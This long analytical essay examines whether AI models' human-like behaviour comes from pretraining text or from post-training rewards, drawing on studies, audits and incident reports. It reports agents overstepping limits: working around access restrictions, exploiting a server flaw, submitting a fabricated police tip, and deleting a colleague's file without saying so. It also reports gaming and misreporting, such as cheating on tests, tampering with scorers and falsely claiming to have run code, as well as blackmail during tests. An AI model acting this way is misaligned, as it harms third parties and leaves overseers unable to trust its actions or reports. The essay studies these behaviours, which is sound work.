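A short instruction to act like a person does little, and adding detail can make the people a model imitates more alike. The mixture formula implies the opposite. Each new fact should narrow down who is likely to be writing, so two different descriptions should produce increasingly different people. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) began with descriptions that gave only an age and gender, then added education, decision-making style, background and other details. For each description, they recorded a model's internal activity as it answered questions about taste and opinion. In a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average distance between these records fell from 14.38 for the simplest descriptions to 5.90 for the richest.

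The simpler descriptions also gave better predictions in a set of marketing tasks. Models given only a person's age and gender predicted behaviour with 61.8% accuracy, compared with 52.7% for detailed customer profiles written by software and 50.7% for those written by experts. GPT-4o distorted the differences between groups when it rated websites on their behalf. The correlation between the size of the real and simulated disagreements was −0.37, so groups that disagreed more in reality tended to get more similar simulated ratings.

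Binz and colleagues found almost no effect from adding each participant's age, nationality, education and other personal details to the prompt. The change in fit ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations. Their result may differ from the marketing one because of the task or the kind of detail. A customer profile is an idealised description of a type of person, while Binz and colleagues used facts about the participants themselves.

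A detail about a person is more useful if it bears on the behaviour being simulated. In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used records of people playing economic games, such as deciding how much money to put into a shared account. One language model scored the players on various traits based on what they had done, and another then simulated players with those traits. The researchers picked the trait that most improved the predictions, and it also improved predictions for new participants playing under changed rules. Adding more traits brought no clear benefit, and some traits made the predictions worse than giving no description. Profiles from one kind of game also did not reliably predict behaviour in another.

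Kang and colleagues argue that a short list of traits fits far too many people. A model given the same description twice may produce two different people who both match it. Kang and colleagues recommend giving a base model something written by the person being simulated, which conveys the person's vocabulary, mood and habits without anyone having to name them.

When base models simulate people, they sometimes wander off the subject or lose track of what a speaker wants over a long conversation. Kang and colleagues reduced these problems by having a base model write several possible replies and a post-trained model choose one without changing it. The chosen replies scored nearly as high on MAUVE as the base model's own, so a post-trained model can help produce human-like conversation if it only chooses the replies and doesn't write them.

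A model trained on Wikipedia has difficulty writing as someone who doesn't know what is in it. According to Kang and colleagues, base models still make many typical human errors, but usually less often than people do.

### Giving the same answer twice

People don't always give the same answer when a survey repeats a question. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares a model's consistency with that of real respondents, and treats too much consistency as an error. In tests of nine models against data from twenty human sources, the models often answered more consistently than people did and tended to use a narrower part of the answer scale.

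The programming example in the theory section would lead us to expect the opposite, because the model there was less consistent than any of the authors it learned from. Post-training may explain the difference by narrowing the mixture. The details researchers give about each respondent could also make the answers more uniform.

A model can have steadier opinions than people do and still be unreliable on simple tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related versions.

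Much of this fall follows from arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are random, it will get four answers in a row right 0.97⁴, or 89%, of the time. At the same error rate, a teacher with forty essays would have only a 30% chance of getting through them all without a mistake. A small error rate can therefore look like serious inconsistency to someone who uses a model for repetitive work.

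Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so most of the errors were not the kind that a model would copy from careless writers. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, so the test concentrates on tasks that are harder for models than for people. The results are good evidence that current models are unreliable on some easy tasks, but weak evidence that they learned to be unreliable from human text.

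Errors can be consistent or scattered, and a single score does not distinguish the two. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate them by running each task many times and dividing the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose an essay deserves 70 marks. A model that always gives it 60 has a squared bias of 100 and no variance. A model that gives it 60 half the time and 80 the other half has no bias and a variance of 100. Both have the same average squared error, but asking the model again can reveal a problem only in the second case. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

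They measured this on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, using models that included Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. The longer the models reasoned, the more of their error came from variance. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so difficulty could have explained the pattern, and the researchers checked this by comparing attempts at the same question. The attempts that happened to be longer were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were more scattered.

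In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but somewhat more scattered on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Averaging several attempts reduced the scatter, as one would expect if the errors are partly random.

Long chains of human reasoning also give more opportunities for mistakes, so scattered errors don't have to come from imitation. As in long conversations, a small difference early on can lead to a different conclusion. Hägele and colleagues report a survey in which people ranked AI models, well-known humans, animals and organisations. The ones that one group considered more intelligent tended to be considered less coherent by another group. However, the survey compared impressions and didn't measure how the people or animals behaved.

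### Answering "no" and then "yes"

Marks and colleagues show that Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly confirmed in its reasoning that 3 + 5 = 8, then contradicted itself in a reply that began with "No". The model could do the arithmetic, so something else must have produced the first word. Marks and colleagues suspect conflicting ideas about the Assistant. They also cite Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), who documented similar reversals in several assistants.

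Experiments on moral questions suggest a simpler explanation. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked models whether they approved of an action and, separately, whether they opposed it. Answers that reflect disapproval should be "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second, whereas a bias towards "no" will tend to produce that answer to both. Huang also varied the order of the two options and, in some versions, replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

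Each model received a set of scores from −1 to 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an overall bias of −0.74 towards "no". The word itself accounted for −0.40 of this, and a preference for whichever option was printed last accounted for −0.33. The model's preference for rejecting or endorsing the action, measured with the neutral labels, was 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero, so its bias towards "no" did not reflect a tendency to judge the action negatively.

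If the same habit affects arithmetic, the model may have written "No" before the sum had any effect on its reply. A statement that the equation was incorrect would then be a natural continuation, even though it was false. This is a guess, because Huang used moral dilemmas and the question about 3 + 5 did not list options. But this explanation does not require a belief that the sum is wrong or a conflict between ideas about the Assistant.

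People sometimes say "no, sorry, yes" in conversation. In writing, someone who notices the mistake will usually delete it before anyone sees it, which is one reason such reversals are rare in online text. A model cannot delete a word it has already written in its reply, so it can only add a correction. The corrected answer looks like a slip of the tongue, which is an odd thing for a model to have learned from written text.

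Survey researchers have known for decades that people's answers also depend on the wording of a question. But in a study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), cited by Huang, models contradicted themselves on differently worded pairs of questions far more than human sensitivity to wording would explain.

The bias also takes different forms in different models. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6-Luna had almost no preference for either word, but it had a preference of 0.42 for endorsing whatever the question proposed, even when the answers had neutral labels. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even stronger bias towards "no" than Haiku. Newer models were not generally less biased than older ones. Such different biases would be difficult to explain by human text alone, since all these models learned from a great deal of it.

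Huang also had the models state their decisions in their own words instead of choosing from options, and used separate models to record what each had decided. Two families of recording models agreed on 99.3% of the decisions that both had scored. The decisions also correlated fairly well with the models' ratings on numerical scales, typically at 0.87. A model's judgement can therefore be much more stable than its yes-or-no answers suggest, and a user may get more consistent decisions by asking for them in full sentences.

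## Reports and audits of released assistants

Huang could ask a model many versions of a question and count the answers. Many of the best-known examples of human-like behaviour come from less systematic sources, such as product announcements, testers' transcripts and users' complaints. These usually describe what a model did once, without establishing why.

### A break from a coding demonstration

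In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer. The model receives screenshots and responds with mouse movements, clicks and typed text. While staff were recording demonstrations, Claude "suddenly took a break from our coding demo" and began looking through photographs of Yellowstone National Park, according to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*.

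Anthropic gave the incident one sentence and did not explain its cause. The model may have behaved like a bored office worker because the web has plenty of writing by people who put off their work, but it may also have just made a mistake. It has to count pixels in a screenshot to know where to click, so it could have clicked in the wrong place, opened a page of photographs and continued with whatever was on the screen. Anthropic had trained it to use computers on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access, so a web page full of pictures was unfamiliar. It also made many mistakes in general, scoring 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of computer use on which people generally score 70 to 75%.

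During another demonstration, Claude accidentally clicked to stop a long screen recording, and Anthropic lost all the footage. Nobody would attribute that click to human writing. Opening the Yellowstone photographs seems to need such an explanation mainly because a person might have wanted to look at them. The screenshots and clicks could help show why Claude opened them. If a misplaced click opened the page, it was probably an ordinary error, but a typed search for Yellowstone would be harder to explain as a mistake.

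### Assistants that describe themselves as people

Marks and colleagues collected several cases in which an assistant wrote as though it had a body. A Claude model running a vending machine promised to hand over a customer's order in person, and claimed to be wearing a navy blazer and red tie. Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked why humans crave sugar, referred to "our ancestors" and "our biology". Marks and colleagues also cite Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), who found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. The model also claimed to have made mistakes while using the laptop, such as miscopying a number that had wrapped onto a second line of the screen.

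Marks and colleagues propose that the network draws on personas from pretraining, many of them human, and sometimes writes the Assistant as a literal person. This explains the blazer claim well, since training is unlikely to have rewarded claims about clothing. The role probably contributed, because the model was running a shop and talking to customers, and in most writing a shopkeeper who offers to deliver something is a person.

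It is less clear why o3 claimed to have run code on a laptop. Programmers often write that they ran something on their own machine, so human text is a likely source for the wording. But OpenAI also trained o3 to run code with a tool, and a model that has learned to report the results of code may go on doing so when the tool is missing. If training scores only the final answer, it also doesn't discourage a false account of how the model reached it. These explanations are compatible, since human text may have supplied the mention of a laptop while later training made the model likely to claim that it had run code at all.

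Marks and colleagues also discuss emotional language. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning and decisions seemed to get worse when it did. Gemini models have also expressed extreme distress when they struggled with coding tasks. Marks and colleagues think it likely that the network is predicting how a person in the Assistant's position would react. They point out that some of these reactions seem to make the model worse at its task, so rewards for doing the task well are unlikely to have produced them.

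That is a good argument against a reward for success as the cause, but a reward for something else could have encouraged emotional language by accident. The length of the task may also matter. After several failed attempts and apologies, the text resembles an account by someone who is close to giving up, and each despairing sentence makes another one more likely. Some of the language may not come directly from people. Marks and colleagues suggest that if developers left emotional expression alone in post-training, assistants would probably mimic earlier assistants in particular.

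It is also unclear whether panic makes the play worse, because a hopeless position could cause both the panic and the bad play. To find out, a researcher could stop the game after a panicked message, delete the emotional sentences from the model's record and let the model continue from the same position. If it played better than it did with those sentences left in, they were probably causing some of the bad play.

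### The goblin investigation

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is unusual in tracing a habit to its source in training. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the model's launch in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked for specific verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked to include them in the check. The word "goblin" had become 175% more frequent since the launch, and "gremlin" 52%.

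This did not seem especially alarming, but with GPT-5.4 the increase was larger, and OpenAI looked at which replies contained the creatures. Users could choose between several personalities for ChatGPT, and one of them was called "Nerdy". Its *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message, told it to be playful and to avoid taking itself too seriously. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT replies and 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5% of replies contained the remaining 33.3%, so the word was about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy replies:

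$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx 78$$

OpenAI took this concentration as evidence against a broad internet trend, which should have affected all replies more evenly. The argument is weak on its own, because the instructions alone could have produced a concentration like this through ordinary conditioning. A base model asked to continue text by a playful enthusiast might also mention goblins more often, because such people probably do. OpenAI accepts that the instructions partly explained the quirkiness.

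OpenAI found stronger evidence in the training records, where it compared outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward intended to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. It favoured a playful style that often included such creatures, although nobody had set out to reward them. Small preferences of this kind compound over repeated training. If each of ten rounds made a word 20% more frequent, it would end up about six times as frequent as before (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2).

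OpenAI had applied this reward only to replies written under the Nerdy instructions, so it did not directly explain why goblins also appeared in other replies. The company therefore counted mentions of goblins at different points in training, with and without those instructions. As mentions increased under the instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. In an invented example, a rise from 78 to 156 mentions per 10,000 Nerdy replies would go with a rise from 1 to 2 per 10,000 ordinary replies. Most mentions would still be in Nerdy replies, even though the habit had spread to ordinary ones.

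OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could have spread the habit further. Reinforcement learning makes the word more common in the model's outputs, developers use some of those outputs for fine-tuning, and the next model learns the word from them. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also turned out to be tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

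OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned the creatures less often. If Nerdy still accounted for two-thirds of the mentions, removing its instructions would have caused a drop of about that size even if the model itself had not changed. GPT-5.5 is more informative because it never had a Nerdy personality. It still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, because its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. By then the habit no longer depended on the instructions that had first encouraged it.

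For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out examples with creature words. As a stopgap, it instructed GPT-5.5 not to use such words in Codex, its coding product.

OpenAI does not describe retraining the same model without the reward, which would be the most direct test. But the preference in the reward, the rise during training and the examples in the later data all support the view that the reward caused the increase. The models learned from human text what a goblin is and what kind of writer mentions one, but that does not explain why mentions of goblins rose by 175%. A user who saw only the replies could easily have attributed the habit to the fantasy fans and programmers in the pretraining data.

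### Checks that separate the causes

The goblin investigation suggests how to test other habits. The table shows what we expect in the simplest cases, where a habit comes only from human text or only from a reward.

| Check | Human text is the cause | A reward is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Try the base model | The habit is already common in similar contexts | The habit is rare |
| Compare checkpoints | It is present before post-training and does not grow | It grows during reinforcement learning |
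| Audit the reward | Outputs with the habit score no higher | Outputs with the habit score higher |
| Remove the suspect text and retrain | The habit fades | The habit mostly remains |

To check whether an assistant's habit was already present in its base model, a tester should give the base model the same conversation, including the instructions, because a base model that is continuing a news article is unlikely to mention a goblin or a blazer. If the habit appears in one reply out of 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Finding the habit in the base model does not prove that it came from people, since recent base models were also trained on the output of earlier assistants.

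Comparing checkpoints on the same prompts shows when a habit grew. If the prompts differ, a change in how people use the product could look like a change in the model. OpenAI could not have separated the two from its production figures alone, but it also measured mentions with and without the Nerdy instructions.

To audit a reward, a developer compares the scores of outputs for the same task *x*:

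$$\Delta(x) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid x, \text{habit}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid x, \text{no habit}]$$

Something other than the habit itself may cause a positive difference in reward. For example, replies that mention goblins may also have better jokes. Replacing "goblin" with "problem" and scoring the reply again would show how much the word itself adds to the score. Even if it adds nothing, the word can still spread during training, because reinforcement learning raises the probability of everything in a high-scoring output.

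Removing text from the training data is the most direct test of the human explanation, but also the most expensive, because it means training a new model. Anthropic has blamed pretraining text for a prominent case in which Claude resorted to blackmail during tests. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company believes that the behaviour originally came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". It also claims that newer models no longer behave this way. That wouldn't show that the text was the cause, since further training can suppress a habit from any source. Tice and colleagues found better evidence that such text matters. Their small models chose fewer misaligned actions after the researchers removed most text about AI from the training data.

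Only developers can carry out most of these checks on commercial models. Outsiders can usually change only the situation a model is given, as Aditya and Gerson did with several openly available models. In one case, they asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors. The company's documents included a legal review showing that its main client used the product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model tried to expose this, for example by adding a warning to the email. The rate fell to 0% when the review contained nothing troubling, and to 35% when the researchers removed only the ethical content. It fell to about 3% only after they also removed several other possible motives.

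The model's explanations of its actions were unreliable. It gave many reasons, and removing the one it gave most often did not have the largest effect. Aditya and Gerson also warn that it can be hard to know exactly what an edit to the prompt has changed.

For the AI shopkeeper that claimed to be wearing a blazer, a similar test could replace the vending machine with an online shop, or state in every message that an AI runs the business. If the claim no longer appeared, the physical setting or the lack of a reminder would partly explain it. Such a test can identify what triggers a behaviour, but not which stage of training produced it.

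### Unintended actions on real websites

Developers also search large numbers of records for unwanted behaviour, which is less selective than relying on single anecdotes. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of incident on real websites and servers. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

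Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a page about an unsolved homicide, it filled in the Philadelphia police's tip form, claiming to "recall seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, though the page contained no description of a suspect. The police system flagged the message as spam, and nobody passed it on for investigation.

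The wording of the tip is probably imitation, because people who fill in such forms usually say what they saw. Imitation explains much less well why the model submitted the form. Its task was to do something on the page, and a form is an obvious thing to use. The instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. A person with the same instructions would presumably have known not to send the police an invented tip. The model did not apply that unstated standard, much as models in Yang and colleagues' experiments often missed requirements that applied only in certain cases.

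Most of the incidents were examples of what Anthropic calls *persistence*, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the findings. When a model could not finish a task as given, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping. Models may have learned this from the many stubborn people who write online about doing the same, but reinforcement learning that rewards finished tasks would also favour persistence, even if no human had ever behaved that way. Anthropic thinks clearer limits in the task descriptions might have prevented some of the failures, but notes that people give models ambiguous tasks every day.

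The findings do not show how common any of this is. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of records it reviewed. In September 2026, Anthropic did give a figure for an earlier review of more serious incidents, in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had Claude examine 9.2 million records that showed signs of internet access, and found the four incidents already known and no others as severe. That is less than one incident per two million records, but most of those records probably came from tasks that offered little opportunity for a break-in, so the risk in a task that does offer one could be far higher.

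### How often agents cheat

Testers compare models by giving them all the same tasks. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary work. An *agent* here is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. Other kinds of cheating include tampering with the program that scores the work.

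Gray Swan averaged each model's cheating rate over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and its cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's models ranged from 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6%. The seven lowest rates all belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic models. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to dismiss, but the smallest differences mean little, since a model that cheated in one run out of five in a single scenario, and never in the other 24, would also average 0.8%.

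If the developers' pretraining text is broadly similar, it can't explain most of this gap or the different rates of guessing on AA-Omniscience. Post-training is again the most likely cause. Differences in ability may also contribute, because a shortcut is more useful when a model can't do the task properly.

But the spread does not rule out human text as the source of the tendency. Every model may start with a strong tendency to cut corners, learned from human text, which some developers have trained away. Or models may start with almost no such tendency, and badly designed rewards have taught some of them to cheat. Either history could produce the same rates. Base models could help to distinguish the two, but they rarely follow instructions well enough to complete such tasks. Checkpoints from early in post-training would be more useful. If cheating rose during reinforcement learning, as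 mentions of goblins did, the reward would be more likely to be the cause.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measured cheating in cybersecurity tasks that require a model to find a hidden string of characters. It counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the scope of the task or broke its rules. The figures appear in *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report. GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and the other four models did so in 7.8% to 12.6% of runs. The institute treats these rates as lower bounds because the language model it used to detect cheating may have missed some cases. It concluded that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model, including training meant to keep it within its instructions, and not only on its ability.

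Models sometimes cheated even when they knew the rules. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out. In October 2026, the institute also found that a model often called an action harmful when asked about it, yet took that action in a test.

Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so passes obtained by cheating made up about 15% of those runs and 37% of the passes. An earlier audit by NIST, the American standards agency, found cheating in only 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks.

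Stricter instructions reduced the models' cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more. Because the rate depends on the instructions, no single figure can describe how often a model cheats in general. When they still cheated, the models searched the web for published solutions less often and probed the testing system more.

### Reports without a denominator

*Reward Hacking in the Wild* collects complaints about AI agents from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. The project's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* counts 3,607 complaints. A language model sorted them into overlapping categories, labelling 43.4% as overeagerness, which is close to straying from the task, and 2.3% as excessive exploration, which sounds most like the Yellowstone incident. The project stresses that these are users' reports, not verified events.

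The percentages describe complaints, which leave out the cases where an agent worked properly, so they cannot show how often agents go wrong. A behaviour that occurs once in a million conversations would produce about 1,000 examples in a billion, enough to make it look common.

People are also more likely to report some errors than others. Suppose an agent makes 100 misclicks for every amusing detour that resembles human procrastination. If people report half of the detours and one misclick in 200, the two will be equally common in the reports. The reports will then exaggerate how human the agent's mistakes are, even if every report is true.

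Many anecdotes are about models that are no longer available, so nobody outside the company can repeat the conversation or test other explanations. Anthropic has retired the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that looked at the photographs. Researchers can test whether later models still behave this way, but those models were trained differently, so the tests cannot establish why it happened in 2024.

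## How well human likeness predicts what a model will do

Predicting an assistant's behaviour is a harder test of the comparison with people than explaining it afterwards, when it is usually possible to think of someone who might have done the same odd thing. When a developer trains a model to answer the input *x* with the output *y*, Marks and colleagues propose asking what sort of character would give that answer. Training should make the Assistant more like that character, even in situations the training examples never mention.

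The rule doesn't cover everything that can change an assistant, such as the human characters in *Story Imprinting*. It is also much easier to apply once the results are known. Emergent misalignment fits the theory, but if the models trained on insecure code had stayed harmless, someone could have said that most insecure code comes from well-meaning programmers who don't know any better. It is harder to come up with an alternative explanation like this for the archaic bird names. A forecaster should therefore write down the forecast before the experiment, along with the results that would count against it.

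### A worked forecast

Suppose a developer wants an assistant to keep its system prompt confidential. If a user asks about the prompt, the assistant could reply "I don't know" or "I can't say". Both replies protect the prompt, but "I don't know" is untrue. Marks and colleagues predict that training a model to give that answer would make the Assistant more willing to lie, so they prefer "I can't say". They don't report an experiment testing this prediction.

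The forecaster first lists characters who might say "I don't know" when given the prompt. One is willing to lie, and another is honest but has overlooked the prompt. An honest, attentive character would almost never say it. The table applies Bayes' rule to a single training example, using invented numbers.

| Character | Share before | Chance of saying "I don't know" | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
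| Honest and attentive | 98% | 0.1% | 9% |
| Willing to lie | 1% | 50% | 45.5% |
| Honest but inattentive | 1% | 50% | 45.5% |

The example is strong evidence against the honest, attentive character, but it doesn't distinguish the liar from the character who missed the prompt. A liar would deceive users about other things too, while an inattentive Assistant would miss other instructions. The rest of the training data may show which character is more likely. If the system prompt also says to reply in French, and the Assistant answers "Je ne sais pas", it has evidently read the prompt. A forecaster who expects more lying should check that the data contain examples like this.

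To test the forecast, the developer could fine-tune one copy of the model on "I don't know" and another on "I can't say", using the same questions. The developer would then give both copies a new kind of confidential information, such as a note that a kettle has a faulty switch, and a customer would ask whether the kettle has any known faults. The forecast is that the "I don't know" copy will deny the fault more often. With 1,000 such questions per copy and a denial rate of around 4%, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 2 percentage points. The forecaster could therefore set 5 points in advance as the smallest gap that counts as a success.

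The forecast fails if the two copies deny faults about equally often, even if both lie more than the original model did, because training in secrecy would then be the likely cause. It also fails if the "I don't know" copy lies only about its system prompt. A defender of the theory could reasonably propose a character who is honest but tells small lies to protect a confidence, like a receptionist who says that the boss is out, but that character has to be on the list before the experiment.

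### People and models as forecasters

The simplest prediction from human likeness, that a model will choose what people choose, can be wrong. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025), participants made decisions about risk, delayed payments, sharing money and strategy, then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. They earned a bonus for predictions close to GPT-4o's average choice. In every problem, their average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's.

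He and colleagues describe a participant's prediction with the formula

$$\text{prediction} = \rho\,a + (1-\rho)\,\bar{a} + r\,b$$

where *a* is the participant's own choice, *ā* is the average human choice, and *b* is the difference between the model's choice and that average. The number ρ measures how far people project their own preferences onto the model, and *r* measures how much of its difference from people they anticipate. Suppose people give away 30 of 100 dollars on average and the model gives away 50, so that *b* is 20. Someone who would give 10, with ρ at 0.3 and *r* at 0.2, will predict 28. A perfect forecaster would have ρ at 0 and *r* at 1, and would predict 50.

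Participants with more experience of AI did no better. Predictions were substantially more accurate when the researchers repeated the experiment with people as the target. So reasoning from oneself works tolerably well for predicting people but is misleading for GPT-4o. The persona rule is less crude, because it is about what a helpful assistant would do for somebody else. But anyone who applies it by asking "what would I do?" will probably make the same mistake.

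Another way to predict what a model will do is to ask it. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how twelve models and model settings behaved on nine tests, then had them predict their own behaviour. In one test, the models predicted how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected, for each of various academic subjects. The table shows how well several kinds of forecast correlated with the measured behaviour, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

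| Basis of the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, from the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, from the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

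A model's answers about itself contained almost no information specific to that model, and they were flattering. Models predicted rates of harmful behaviour for themselves that were 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than for AI agents in general.

The last row is the most useful for forecasting. Assistants have much in common, so the behaviour of other assistants can predict what a model will do better than introspection or a comparison with people. But on a test of whether agents break the policies they work under, the models differed so much from one another that other models' behaviour had a correlation of −0.09 with the target model's.

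### Forecasting the effects of fine-tuning

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing Marks and colleagues' rule. Its forecasters estimated the chance that fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would increase a given bad behaviour, such as flattery or deception. The benchmark has more than 5,000 questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of behaviour.

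Chen and colleagues scored the forecasts partly by *AUC*, the chance that a forecaster rates a random case where the behaviour increased as riskier than a random case where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. Leading models, shown 100 of the training examples, scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models that forecast their own fine-tuning scored 0.45.

The researchers did much better by dividing the problem. They had one model investigate the dataset and write a report, and another rate how coherently the data encouraged each of the 16 kinds of behaviour. A simple statistical formula then combined four numbers:

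$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\alpha + \beta_2\gamma + \beta_3 B + \beta_4 b$$

Here *p* is the forecast, α is how often the behaviour had increased in earlier experiments, γ is the dataset's rating for that behaviour, *B* is the dataset's highest rating for any of the 16 behaviours, and *b* is how often the model misbehaved in this way before fine-tuning. This system reached an AUC of 0.80 on new datasets and on models stronger than any it had learned from.

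The formula relied almost entirely on *B*. In predicting whether training on bad business advice would make a model deceptive, knowing how strongly the data encouraged bad behaviour of any kind helped more than knowing how strongly they encouraged deception. We'd expect this if fine-tuning changes a model's general character, and it is good evidence for the rule. Leading models forecast badly without this help, which is less encouraging, since their training data presumably included a good deal about emergent misalignment.

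The gain in accuracy was also moderate. The system's *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), was 0.134. The behaviour increased in about 22% of the test cases, so a forecaster who answered "22%" every time would have scored about 0.172. The researchers tested only fine-tuning on 1,000 examples and measured behaviour with multiple-choice questions. When they used the forecasts to remove suspect training data, models chose fewer bad answers on those questions in most cases, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

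### Recognising a persona with a base model

If post-training selects a persona that the base model has already learned, the base model should be able to recognise that persona's writing. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) tests this with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Amram gave the post-trained version a secret system prompt. In one case, he told it that it wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity to do so here, and should therefore act helpful, harmless and honest. The model then gave advice on everyday dilemmas, such as what to do after a cashier hands over too much change. Amram removed every answer with a visible sign of the prompt.

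The base model scored each remaining answer *x* to a question *q* twice, once after a description *A* of an assistant with the secret wish and once after a neutral description *B*:

$$\Lambda(x) = \ln P(x \mid A, q) - \ln P(x \mid B, q)$$

A positive value means the answer is more likely after the description of the secretly harmful assistant. One answer carries little information, so Amram added up the values for 30 answers. For comparison, Amram asked both GPT-4.1 and the model that wrote the answers which of the two prompts had produced each answer. The table gives the AUC for each method, including versions in which the model loved a certain thing and wrote only lists of numbers.

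| Hidden prompts to tell apart | Base model's probabilities | Asking the writer | Asking GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret wish to harm or no prompt (advice) | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Love of owls or trains (numbers) | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Love of owls or eagles (numbers) | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

A base model from a different family, Qwen2.5, still reached 0.82 on the secret wish to harm. The other family's post-trained model reached only 0.61, even with the exact prompts. What distinguishes these answers therefore seems to come partly from text both base models learned from, as the persona theory predicts.

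This result supports the theory's claim about where personas come from more than it supports using the theory to predict behaviour. The model with the secret wish was no more harmful than usual, even when Amram gave it opportunities to do harm, so anyone who detected the prompt and predicted harm would have been wrong. The result can also be explained without a character that has wishes, because words in a description make certain later words slightly more likely, and post-training may leave many of these associations in place.

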